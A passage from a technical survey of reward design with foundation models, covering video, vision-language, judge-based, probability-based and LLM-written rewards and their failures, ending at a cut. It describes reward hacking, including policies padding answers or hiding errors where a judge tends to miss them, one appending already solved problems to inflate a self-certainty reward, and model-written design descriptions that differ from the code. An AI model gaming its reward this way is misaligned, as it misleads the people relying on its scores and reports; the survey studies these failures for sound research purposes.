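RoboCLIP did poorly in later comparisons by the developers of competing methods. *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the paper's own method on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, and RoboCLIP failed on almost all of them. In the window-closing task, the arm approached the window but did not close it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gave RoboCLIP demonstrations to compare with, and agents trained with RoboCLIP had no success on four other MetaWorld tasks.

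TeViR has a model generate the goal. At the start of each episode, a video diffusion model receives the first camera picture and a sentence such as "Close a window." It then generates a sequence of eight frames that runs from the starting scene to the completed task. The reward at each step is

r = σ(z, ẑₕ) + 0.125·h + [1 if σ(z, ẑ_final) > θ] + r_RND

Here z is a compressed version of the current camera views, ẑₕ is the best-matching generated frame among those the agent has unlocked so far, h is that frame's place in the sequence, and σ is the cosine. The agent unlocks the next frame only when its current view is similar enough to the last frame it unlocked, which discourages it from skipping steps. The threshold θ for this similarity is between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the task. The last term is the RND novelty bonus that Diffusion Reward also uses.

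Without any reward from the environment, TeViR did much better than VIPER and Diffusion Reward, which failed on most of the eight tasks within two million training steps. But TeViR did not reach 100% success on some tasks. Chen and colleagues explain that without a true success signal, the agent can settle on behaviour that only approximates the generated frames. On a real robot arm, they added a success signal from a separate classifier and let people intervene during training. TeViR then reached 100% on two tasks, compared with 65% and 90% for the success signal alone.

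GenReward, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, starts from CogVideoX, a video generator whose developers trained it on large video datasets. It has two rewards based on a generated goal video:

- The video-level reward is the cosine between 16 frames of the agent's history and 16 frames of the goal video, in the generator's internal representation.
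- For the frame-level reward, CLIP first picks the generated frame that best matches the task description. Another network, trained on the agent's own experience, then estimates how likely the agent is to reach that scene after its current action.

GenReward adds its video and frame rewards to the environment's own reward, r = α·r_video + β·r_frame + r_env. Compared with using only the environment's detailed step-by-step reward, this raised the average return from 398 to 822 on a bin-picking task and from 154 to 814 on placing an object on a shelf.

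In these experiments the environment's own reward already defined the task, and the generated goal could be quite inaccurate. The videos for the MetaWorld tasks came from a generator fine-tuned on recordings of real robots handling other objects, with prompts such as "pick up the blue fork". When Wang and colleagues used goal videos in which objects jumped from place to place, the return on a pick-and-place task was 574, compared with 796 with normal goal videos and 454 with the environment's reward alone. A rough goal can apparently speed up learning when another reward defines the task, but these results don't show whether a generated video could define the task by itself.

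### Which plausible outcome becomes the goal

A video diffusion model samples one of many plausible continuations. If the instruction is to clear a cup from the middle of the table, one sample may show the cup in the sink and another on a shelf. The owner may want only one of these outcomes or may not care which.

TeViR draws a new sample for every episode, so the same final scene could earn a high reward in one episode and a low one in the next. Suppose the reward is the cosine similarity between the scene and the goal, represented by unit vectors s and g. If the agent can't see which goal the generator drew, its expected reward is E[s · g] = s · E[g], so the best scene is the one closest in direction to the average of the goals. For instance, if half the samples have the vector (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), a scene that matches either goal exactly earns 0.5 on average, while a scene halfway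 between them, (0.71, 0.71), earns 0.71. The halfway scene might match neither outcome. If the goals were a cup in the sink and a cup on the shelf, for example, it might be a cup on the floor between them.

Keeping a single generated video throughout training would avoid this, but the goal would depend on which video the generator happened to produce. The owner could watch the video before training and reject it if it is bad, which is easier than writing a reward function.

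In practice, training on the domain considerably narrows the range of samples. Chen and colleagues trained their generator on 30 expert videos per task and camera view, covering the same tasks the agents then learned. In MetaWorld, a scripted controller produced these videos, presumably doing each task in much the same way every time. The expert videos therefore largely determine the goal, as they do in VIPER, and the sentence mainly selects which trained task the generator shows. Chen and colleagues leave training on internet-scale data to future work.

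They also tested what happens when some of the generated frames are irrelevant or in the wrong order. With 12.5% wrong frames, success fell from 96.7% to 56.7% on closing a window and from 100% to 86.7% on pressing a handle. With 25% wrong frames, it fell to 33.3% on the window task and 26.7% on the handle task.

Wang and colleagues used a generator without fine-tuning in one set of experiments. On a simulated walking task, the return was 782 with a generated goal video, 784 with a real one and 640 with only the environment's reward. The generated video was about as useful as the real one, although here too the environment's reward defined what counted as walking.

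### Turning similarity into a yes or no

A cosine of 0.30 doesn't tell anyone whether the task is finished. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned CLIP's similarities into a yes-or-no reward by comparing the goal with a list of other possible goals:

p = exp(s·g/τ) / Σ exp(s·g′/τ)

The sum runs over every goal g′ on the list, including g, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences matter. If p exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

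The list has a large effect on the result. Suppose the picture has a cosine of 0.30 with the goal and 0.27 with each alternative, and τ is 0.01. Then p is 0.95 with one alternative on the list and 0.67 with ten, so with a threshold of 0.8, only the first case would earn a reward.

Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The agents received only the CLIP reward, while the researchers also tracked the ground-truth reward. Both rose during training, and the CLIP reward stayed higher. Within their training budget, the researchers never saw the ground-truth reward drop while the CLIP reward kept rising, which would have indicated reward hacking.

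Larger image-text models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents. Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" also worked better than "Open [TASK]", perhaps because captions usually describe what a picture shows rather than an action to perform.

### Rewards in the wrong places

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about similarity rewards in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They studied Montezuma's Revenge, the grid world Minigrid and the survival game Crafter, three games in which success requires a long series of steps. The agent received the game's own sparse reward plus a similarity reward for following a list of written instructions. They had fine-tuned the image-text and video-text models on expert play of these games, so the problems they found are not limited to zero-shot use.

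To test the reward model, researchers altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction so that the behaviour no longer satisfied the instruction. They played recordings backwards, put "do not" in front of instructions, swapped the order of two steps, or removed one. The altered pairs still received high scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must fetch a key and leave the room, agents collected similarity reward across large areas of the map, even for falling off cliffs.

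Huang and colleagues argue that such false positives do more harm than false negatives, where the agent succeeds but gets no reward. In their theoretical argument, they treat the extra reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still obtain. If the estimate is never too high, an existing result limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, but a single overestimate can break that condition. False positives can therefore make the worst case worse, though they don't always.

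Huang and colleagues also started with a perfect artificial reward and introduced errors in two ways. In one version they removed a percentage of the rewards for completing sub-goals, and in the other they added small rewards of 0.1 at wrong locations covering the same percentage of the map. The added rewards, which are false positives, hurt more. But the same percentage need not mean the same number of errors, because there are many more wrong locations than sub-goals. Huang and colleagues also concede that false positives may be less harmful outside their games, which have very sparse rewards and long sequences of steps.

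Their proposed fix, BiMI, rewards the agent only once per instruction, when the similarity exceeds a threshold set from examples of genuine success. BiMI then subtracts from that reward the fraction of recent steps in which the model detected the instruction. If the model detected "climb the ladder" in 30% of those steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.7.

The table gives the scores for one of their two reward models. DEIR is a novelty bonus that doesn't use the instructions.

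| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Similarity and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Similarity with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Similarity with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

BiMI, the repaired similarity reward, clearly helps in Minigrid, but combining it with DEIR, a novelty bonus, is hardly better there than using DEIR alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the combination works much better than either reward alone. In Crafter, BiMI adds little or nothing to DEIR, and the combination does worse than adding no reward.

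### Asking whether the task is done

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about a video, so a designer can ask one whether the robot succeeded. Gumbsch and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL, which received the video and the task description and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. They used only these outputs as the reward to train an agent to pick up a nut with a robot arm and fit it in place. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. Qwen3-VL often returned 1 as soon as the arm had picked up the nut.

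Their repair, Demo2Reward, rewrites the task description and leaves the model unchanged:

1. A person or a scripted controller provides a few successful demonstrations, usually three in simulation, with labels for when the task is complete.
2. The program cuts each demonstration off at every time step, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones.
3. A second vision-language model sees examples of wrong verdicts and proposes a new description.
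4. The program keeps the new description if it improves the score TNR + 0.01·TPR. TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat 100 times. The whole search runs several times from different starting points, and the best description is used for training.

The score strongly favours avoiding false positives. A description that made the model reject everything would score 1.00, while a perfect one would score 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers once it reaches a description that rejects everything, so they run several searches.

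On a can-moving task, the false positive rate fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same demonstrations that the search used, so they probably overstate how well the new description works. The negative examples were all early parts of successful attempts, so they show cans that aren't in place yet, but none that the robot has dropped next to the target.

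The better test is how well agents learn with the new descriptions. Across four MetaWorld tasks, Demo2Reward raised the success rate by up to 40% over the original descriptions, and on one task it came close to training on the ground-truth reward. It also did better than RoboReward, a judge fine-tuned on robot data. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the success rate after around 100 episodes was about 20% higher than with the original description and similar to training with a hand-written success rule. The agents also learned from the demonstrations, which makes real successes easier to find.

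Many of the new descriptions added details that a person might also have included, such as that a mug must be fully under the coffee machine. Others were false, including one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because of how the gripper looked in the picture. That false description led to more accurate verdicts. A description can therefore improve the reward by fitting the model's errors, even if it is less accurate about the scene. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if the visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training.

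### Why the results differ

Limiting agents to one reward per episode probably doesn't explain Baumli and colleagues' better result on its own. Gumbsch and colleagues also gave at most one reward per episode in their main experiments, and the original descriptions still led to poor policies. The limit prevents an agent from collecting the same false positive repeatedly within an episode, as it can with a reward at every step, but the agent can still repeat the false success in every new episode.

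A more likely explanation is that false positives are easier to find in some tasks than in others. On a phone, few screens look like an open calculator unless the calculator is open. In the nut task, the agent must pick up the nut to succeed, so it reaches the false positive first and then has no reason to continue. The same applies to the easy movements that earned reward in Montezuma's Revenge. The experiments can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways, including the models, task length and amount of training.

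Baumli and colleagues' list of alternative goals may also have helped, because a picture had to match the requested goal better than the others. Their list contained only goals that the agent could achieve, so a failed attempt could still match the requested goal best. For the kitchen table, the designer could add "a table with a placemat hiding crumbs" to the list, but only after thinking of that failure.

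## Rewards from language models: verdicts, probabilities and code

A language model can judge text in much the same way as Qwen3-VL judged videos of the nut task. Designers can also compute a reward from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or have it write the reward function as a program, which also works for robots. Researchers mostly use these rewards to train other language models, so the policy here is usually a model π(y|x) that assigns a probability to each answer y to a prompt x.

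### Grading answers against a rubric

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early method by Kwon and colleagues. Users wrote down how they wanted an agent to behave, and a GPT model read an account of what the agent had done and returned a reward. This method can reward qualities such as fairness, which are hard to put into a formula. However, someone has to turn the behaviour into text first, and the training program may have to query the model very often.

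Newer judge models explain their grades. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for evaluating an answer and a critique based on them. It can do this several times for the same answer, filter the results and combine the rest by voting.

Suppose a judge scores answers to an arithmetic problem out of 10, with half the weight on correctness and a quarter each on clarity and completeness. Answer A is correct but consists of a single number. It gets 10 for correctness, 6 for clarity and 4 for completeness, which totals 7.5. Answer B is a page of neat working with a mistake in the middle, and it gets 9 for both clarity and completeness. If the judge notices the mistake, B gets 0 for correctness and 4.5 in total. If not, B gets 10 for correctness and 9.5 in total. A judge that misses the mistake 70% of the time gives B an average of 8.0, so training will favour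 B. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise in B's grade but leaves the bias, because the average approaches 8.0.

Some evidence suggests that real judges favour style in this way. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on RM-Bench, which pairs a good answer with a subtly worse one and varies the length and formatting of both. A pair is easy when the good answer has the more elaborate style and hard when the worse one does. A judge that compared the two answers picked the good one in 70.3% of easy pairs and 51.7% of hard pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A judge that read one answer at a time and said whether it was correct scored 70.7% on easy pairs and 57.8% on hard pairs.

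Both judges used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be harder to mislead. But the problem also affects reward models that don't write verdicts. Skywork-Reward, which was trained on preference data, fell from 89.0% to 46.6% on the hard pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

These figures describe judges grading a fixed set of answers, but training can push the policy towards answers that the judge overrates. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, explain that such answers should exist because a judge compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore get the same score, and if the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training does not favor the valid one.

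The survey sorts the resulting behaviour by what the policy exploits. At the simplest level, the policy adds features that tend to raise scores, such as length, politeness and formatting. It may also invent reasoning to support an answer it reached in another way. At a more advanced level, it exploits weaknesses of the particular judge, for example by hiding errors where that judge tends to miss them. The survey presents this as a progression that comes with more capable policies. The progression is a hypothesis that organises many separate findings, rather than a result from one experiment.

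### The reward implied by two models

A designer can also compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same answer. Suppose a developer starts with a model π₁ and trains it on a reward r, with a KL penalty of weight λ, until it reaches the best possible policy π₂. Taking logarithms of the formula for that optimum, π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x), and solving for the reward gives

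r(x,y) = c(x) + λ·log[ π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ], with c(x) = λ·log Z(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt. We can't work it out from the two models, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves π₂ unchanged. We can therefore use the formula to rank answers to the same prompt, but not to compare answers to different prompts.

The table shows a small example for the prompt "How do I clean a wooden table?", with λ = 1 and c(x) = 0.

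| Answer | π₁ | π₂ | log π₂ | log(π₂/π₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a damp cloth | 0.500 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.47 |
| Use bleach | 0.400 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.39 |
| I don't know | 0.099 | 0.09 | −2.41 | −0.10 |
| Use a damp cloth, then dry the wood | 0.001 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 2.30 |

A reward based on log π₂ alone ranks the last answer below bleach because that answer is rare, but the log-ratio ranks it first because training made it ten times more probable. The log-ratio therefore gives higher rewards to answers that training made more probable, whether or not they are common.

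The log-ratio is also sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If π₁ had assigned 0.004 to the last answer instead of 0.001, that answer's reward would have been 0.92. The log-ratio gives a reward for any two models that assign a positive probability to every answer, including two base models from different developers, or a model before and after training on bad advice. If the training that produced π₂ encouraged answers recommending bleach, the log-ratio will reward those answers.

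Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula. Developers of reward models commonly assume that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When we substitute the log-ratio for r, c(x) cancels. For the answers in the table, people would prefer the damp cloth to bleach with probability σ(0.47 + 1.39), or about 86%. A developer can adjust π₂ until these probabilities fit a set of human choices, without training a separate reward model. Li and colleagues point out that the method still needs preference data.

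In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a related method. They pretrain a model to measure the difference between two policies, then use this measure to train a policy towards a target policy. The designer still has to choose a target that behaves as intended.

### The claim that a next-token predictor already contains a reward

Li and colleagues go further and claim that a general-purpose reward is already present in any language model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it:

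1. For a text s, the model gives each possible next token a score Q(s,a), called a logit. It then chooses tokens with probabilities π̂(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), where α is a temperature.
2. A method called inverse soft Q-learning looks for a function Q that makes an expert's choices as probable as possible under the same rule. In this method, Q(s,a) stands for the reward for choosing a plus the value of everything that follows.
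3. Next-token training also makes the choices in its data as probable as possible, so the logits are a solution to the same problem.
4. Subtracting the value of what follows leaves the reward for a single token, r̂(s,a) = α·log π̂(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). Here s′ is the text with the new token added, and V(s) = α·log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α), summed over all tokens.
5. When we add up the rewards for a whole answer, every V except the first cancels, leaving r̂(x,y) = α·log π̂(y|x) + V(x).

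This reward ranks answers to the same prompt by their log-probability. It is the text equivalent of VIPER's reward, which is the log-probability of a video.

The quality of the reward depends on an assumption about the people who wrote the training text. Li and colleagues assume that these writers chose their words almost optimally for the true reward, with some randomness, so that better answers were exponentially more probable. An answer that is common in the data must then also be good. The assumption is plausible for a collection of carefully written solutions, but much less so for the internet as a whole, where a popular mistake can appear more often than its correction.

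Step 3 also needs a qualification. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats inverse soft Q-learning as next-token training plus an extra term that ties the values of successive steps together. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) therefore claims an equivalence only with a reduced form of the method. It also measures each token's reward relative to a baseline rather than using the raw log-probability alone.

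Li and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how far the preferences implied by r̂ can be from those implied by the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that the model and the ideal expert assign to any token in any context. With α = 1, H = 500 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 2.5, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. With the same α and H, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004, which is very demanding because ε is a maximum over every possible context.

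The second bound concerns reinforcement learning on r̂. A small error can put a model that imitates text in an unfamiliar context, where it makes more errors. Li and colleagues show that the original model's shortfall in true reward grows at most with H²ε, while the shortfall of a policy trained on r̂ grows at most with Hε. But a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall. The proof also considers the policy that earns the most r̂, which always gives the most probable answer. As with the coin that always lands heads, this is only desirable if the most probable answer is the best one, which the assumption about the writers guarantees.

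In initial experiments, the reward averaged 70.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 64.6% for the better of the two judges described above and 70.1% for Skywork-Reward. On the hard pairs it scored 49.4%, which is about chance and lower than both judges, so its good average doesn't show that it can separate quality from style.

The prompt also affects what this reward favours. With instructions describing academic preferences, it matched 76.9% of the choices in an academic dataset but only 52.6% in an entertainment dataset. With instructions for entertainment, it matched 30.4% of the academic choices and 72.1% of the entertainment choices. This supports the idea that the model has information about different people's preferences, but the designer still has to specify which preferences to use.

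Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a frozen copy of itself. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the example they show, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short solution. Some of the improvement may come from the model finishing its answers properly.

### Rewarding confidence and agreement

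The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows what to expect when a policy trains on its own frozen log-probabilities. If π₀ is the initial policy and the reward is log π₀(y), then

π∗(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(log π₀(y)/λ) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/λ)

Researchers call this effect sharpening. It never changes the order of the answers, but it moves two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31 at λ = 1, and to 0.99 and 0.01 at λ = 0.1.

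Sharpening can still change which final answer is most common, because many different texts can lead to the same answer. Suppose one text with probability 0.3 ends with the answer 12, and 14 texts with probability 0.05 each end with 15. The model then outputs 15 in 70% of cases. At λ = 1, sharpening squares the probabilities of the texts, and the model outputs 12 in 72% of cases.

Intuitor, the method of Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards a different kind of confidence. At each token of an answer, it measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens in the vocabulary V as equally likely, and it averages the result over the answer:

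self-certainty = average over tokens of −(1/|V|) · Σⱼ log( |V|·pⱼ )

With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.25 each give a self-certainty of 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The formula does not use the correct answer. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more probable.

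*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, bases the reward on agreement instead. The model answers the same question many times, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues compared training on these two rewards with training on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on two mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks.

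| Source of the reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, both rewards work nearly as well as a reward based on the correct answers, and self-certainty does best on code. *TTRL* also reports results close to those from training on the true labels, and finds that the trained model can be more accurate than the majority vote used to train it.

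Such gains from training without correct answers are easier to explain if the model already had most of the skill. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K with self-certainty as its only reward. Before this training, it often responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. It can hardly have learned arithmetic from its own confidence, so the training probably made it use abilities it already had from pretraining. The gains on code fit this explanation, because the models began to write out their reasoning before the program. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether such training does more than sharpen the model's original output distribution.

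Confidence is also easy to exploit. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text had very high self-certainty, which raised the average while accuracy collapsed. In the main experiments, they computed self-certainty with the current policy, so the reward changed with it, and saw no such exploitation. But the current policy has no more information about the correct answer than the frozen copy, and their experiments were fairly short. Training with closely related rewards did collapse, including with one that minimises the entropy of the predictions.

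*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether rewarding average self-certainty leads to lasting improvement. It proposes comparing levels of certainty across several answers to the same question and training on only some of this feedback.

Majority voting has a simpler weakness, which is that it can reinforce a popular wrong answer. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and various other answers the rest of the time. With 64 attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote about four times in five, and with 1,000 attempts it wins almost every time. If the wrong answer gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the KL-penalised optimum at λ = 0.5 raises the wrong answer's share from 40% to 83% and lowers the right answer's from 30% to 8%. The next vote is then even more one-sided. *Tool Verification for Test-Time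 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows from round to round.

How often this happens depends on the questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the most common answer is less likely to be correct in complex reasoning tasks, where the majority may share a systematic error. Voting can correct occasional arithmetic slips, but not a misunderstanding that affects most attempts.

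Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error in majority-vote labels. First, a limited number of attempts may produce an unrepresentative vote. Second, the model's most common answer may be wrong even with unlimited attempts. They conclude that this second error, a bias, is generally impossible to identify without outside information. Their method therefore addresses only the first, by making smaller updates when a vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

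*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also addresses weak votes. It accepts a common answer as correct only under strict conditions and otherwise tries to identify answers that are probably wrong. This should help when the model's attempts disagree, but the model can also be consistently wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* addresses that case by checking answers with external tools, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. The tools provide information that the model's own probabilities lack, but the method only works for tasks that a tool can check.

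### Having the model write the reward function

Early systems let the language model set only the parameters of a reward that people had designed. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes how Language to Rewards translated instructions into settings for a fixed menu of robot motions. Later systems let the model write the whole program, so it also decides which quantities matter and how to combine them. The best-known of these is Eureka, from 2023. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* explains its three main components:

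- The language model reads the source code of the simulator, which tells it which variables it can use.
- It writes a batch of reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each and keeps the best as the starting point for the next batch.
- It receives a written summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and uses this to revise the program.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on most of its tasks, but the system needs a way to decide which policy is best. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as a search for the reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training on R produces and F is a measure of actual performance, such as the success rate. A person has to supply F, which defines the task and acts as a ground-truth reward. The language model then finds a reward that is easier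 to learn from. Diffusion Reward also relied on a separate success signal.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* proposes LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models write both the reward function and the performance measure from a description of the system to be controlled and the goal. LEARN-Opt matched or beat Eureka in the paper's experiments, but the average reward function it produced failed, so it needs several runs to find a good one. If the models misinterpret the task, the same mistake may appear in both the reward function and the measure that is supposed to catch it.

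Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, provide a clear example of a generated reward that nobody revised. They gave GPT-5 part of the source code for Walker, a simulated two-legged body, left out the benchmark's own reward, and asked for a reward that would make it "walk normally". For each task, they generated five programs and kept the one that ran best. For Walker, GPT-5 wrote

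r = exp(−½((v − 1)/0.25)²) + 0.5·(u + 1)/2 + 0.5·exp(−½((h − 1.2)/0.2)²)

where v is the forward speed in metres per second, u measures how upright the torso is, from −1 to 1, and h is its height in metres. The benchmark's reward is

R = S · (5·min(max(v, 0), 1) + 1)/6

where S, between 0 and 1, combines height and uprightness. Both formulas use the same three quantities. The table compares them for a body that is fully upright at a height of 1.2 metres.

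| Behaviour | GPT-5's reward, as a share of the maximum | Benchmark's reward, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 50% | 17% |
| Walking at 0.25 m/s | 51% | 38% |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| Walking at 1.5 m/s | 57% | 100% |
| Walking at 2 m/s | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5 added the terms together, so a body that stands still gets half the maximum reward. The benchmark multiplies them, so good posture can't make up for a lack of movement. An agent that has just learned to stand also gains almost nothing from its first slow steps, because GPT-5's speed term is almost flat at low speeds. Walking at 2 m/s earns no more than standing still. GPT-5's height term also penalises a torso higher than 1.2 metres, which the benchmark doesn't.

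The penalty for speed may be a reasonable reading of the prompt. The source code listed a walking speed of 1 and a running speed of 8, and someone who asks for normal walking may well not want the body to move at twice the walking speed. The penalty counts as an error here because the benchmark's reward is the ground truth. The reward for standing still is harder to defend, since the prompt asked for walking.

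Cao and colleagues used the generated program as a starting point and trained a second model to correct it, using comparisons between pairs of short recordings. In most experiments, a script made these comparisons using the ground-truth reward. Agents learned Walker more slowly with GPT-5's program as the starting point than with a simple rule that only penalised leaning over. On simulated robot-arm tasks, though, GPT-5's programs were the best of the three kinds of starting point tested. The researchers also tested the starting rewards without the learned correction on two of these tasks, and none achieved more than 60% success.

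### What reading the code can reveal

A person can inspect a reward program before training. A careful reader of GPT-5's formula can see that standing still earns half the maximum reward, and can fix this by multiplying the terms. Replacing the first exponential with min(max(v, 0), 1) removes the penalty on speed. A CLIP similarity or a language model's log-probability cannot be repaired this way, because nobody can tell from the network why one answer scores higher than another.

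*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes five levels of evidence about a generated reward: the program has the right format, runs without errors, represents the intended task, leads to the right behaviour after training, or comes with a formal guarantee. When Cao and colleagues chose among five programs, they checked only whether they ran. Reading the code helps in judging the next level, whether a program represents the task, but even for that it has limits.

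A wrong term in a reward program is easier to spot than a missing one. A reward for wiping the kitchen table might correctly measure crumbs and cloth pressure, and a reader may not notice that it ignores the floor. The program is also limited to quantities the computer can measure. "Keep the object stable" is clear in English, but it might refer to the object's angle, contact forces or visible movement.

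In one task that Cao and colleagues tested, a robot arm had to sweep a puck into a hole using camera images, and the reward program had no access to the puck's current position. GPT-5's program therefore gave 90% of the weight to how close the hand was to the puck's starting position and 10% to how close the hand was to the goal. A hand that hovers where the puck began earns most of the reward, whether or not the puck moves. Agents trained only on this program had a success rate near zero. Someone reading the program can see this flaw but can't fix it without a way to measure where the puck is.

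The explanation a language model gives with its reward code may not match the code either. RF-Agent asks the model to describe its design before writing the program. Gao and colleagues found that the description and the program can differ, either because the model makes a mistake or because it later changes the program to fix an error. They added a step that revises the description to match the code. Without this step, a designer who reads only the description could approve a reward that the program doesn't compute.

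Someone who reads the code correctly still can't tell what a policy will do after training on it, because that depends on which behaviours are easiest to find. A program can also match the benchmark's formula and still not capture what people want. When Cao and colleagues asked volunteers to compare recordings of a robot arm opening a window, they found pairs in which most volunteers preferred the attempt with the lower ground-truth reward, because the other attempt looked clumsy or indirect.

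## What training against an imperfect reward does

Every reward described so far contains errors. An error in scoring a behaviour does little harm while the policy rarely shows that behaviour, so the damage depends on which behaviours training makes more common.

### When a proxy can be hacked

In symbols, the reversal that makes a proxy hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define it, is a pair of policies π and π′ whose average returns J under the proxy and the ground-truth reward satisfy

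J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In their example of a robot that cleans rooms, suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, while the proxy gives 1 for each clean room. If the robot can choose any set of rooms to clean, no such pair of policies exists. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1), but is worth less to the owner (2.5 versus 3).

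Randomness creates reversals even in the first case. A robot that always cleans the attic earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while a robot that cleans the kitchen 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.6 and is worth 1.2. A policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often it visits each state and takes each action, so small changes in probabilities can turn almost any disagreement about relative values into a reversal. Skalse and colleagues show that reversals can still occur when considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

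Some cases where the proxy and true rewards rank outcomes in opposite orders hardly matter in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would be worth a great deal but earn little proxy reward. But in experiments by Pan and colleagues, cited by Skalse and colleagues, training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the best policy under the proxy is worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition.

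### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

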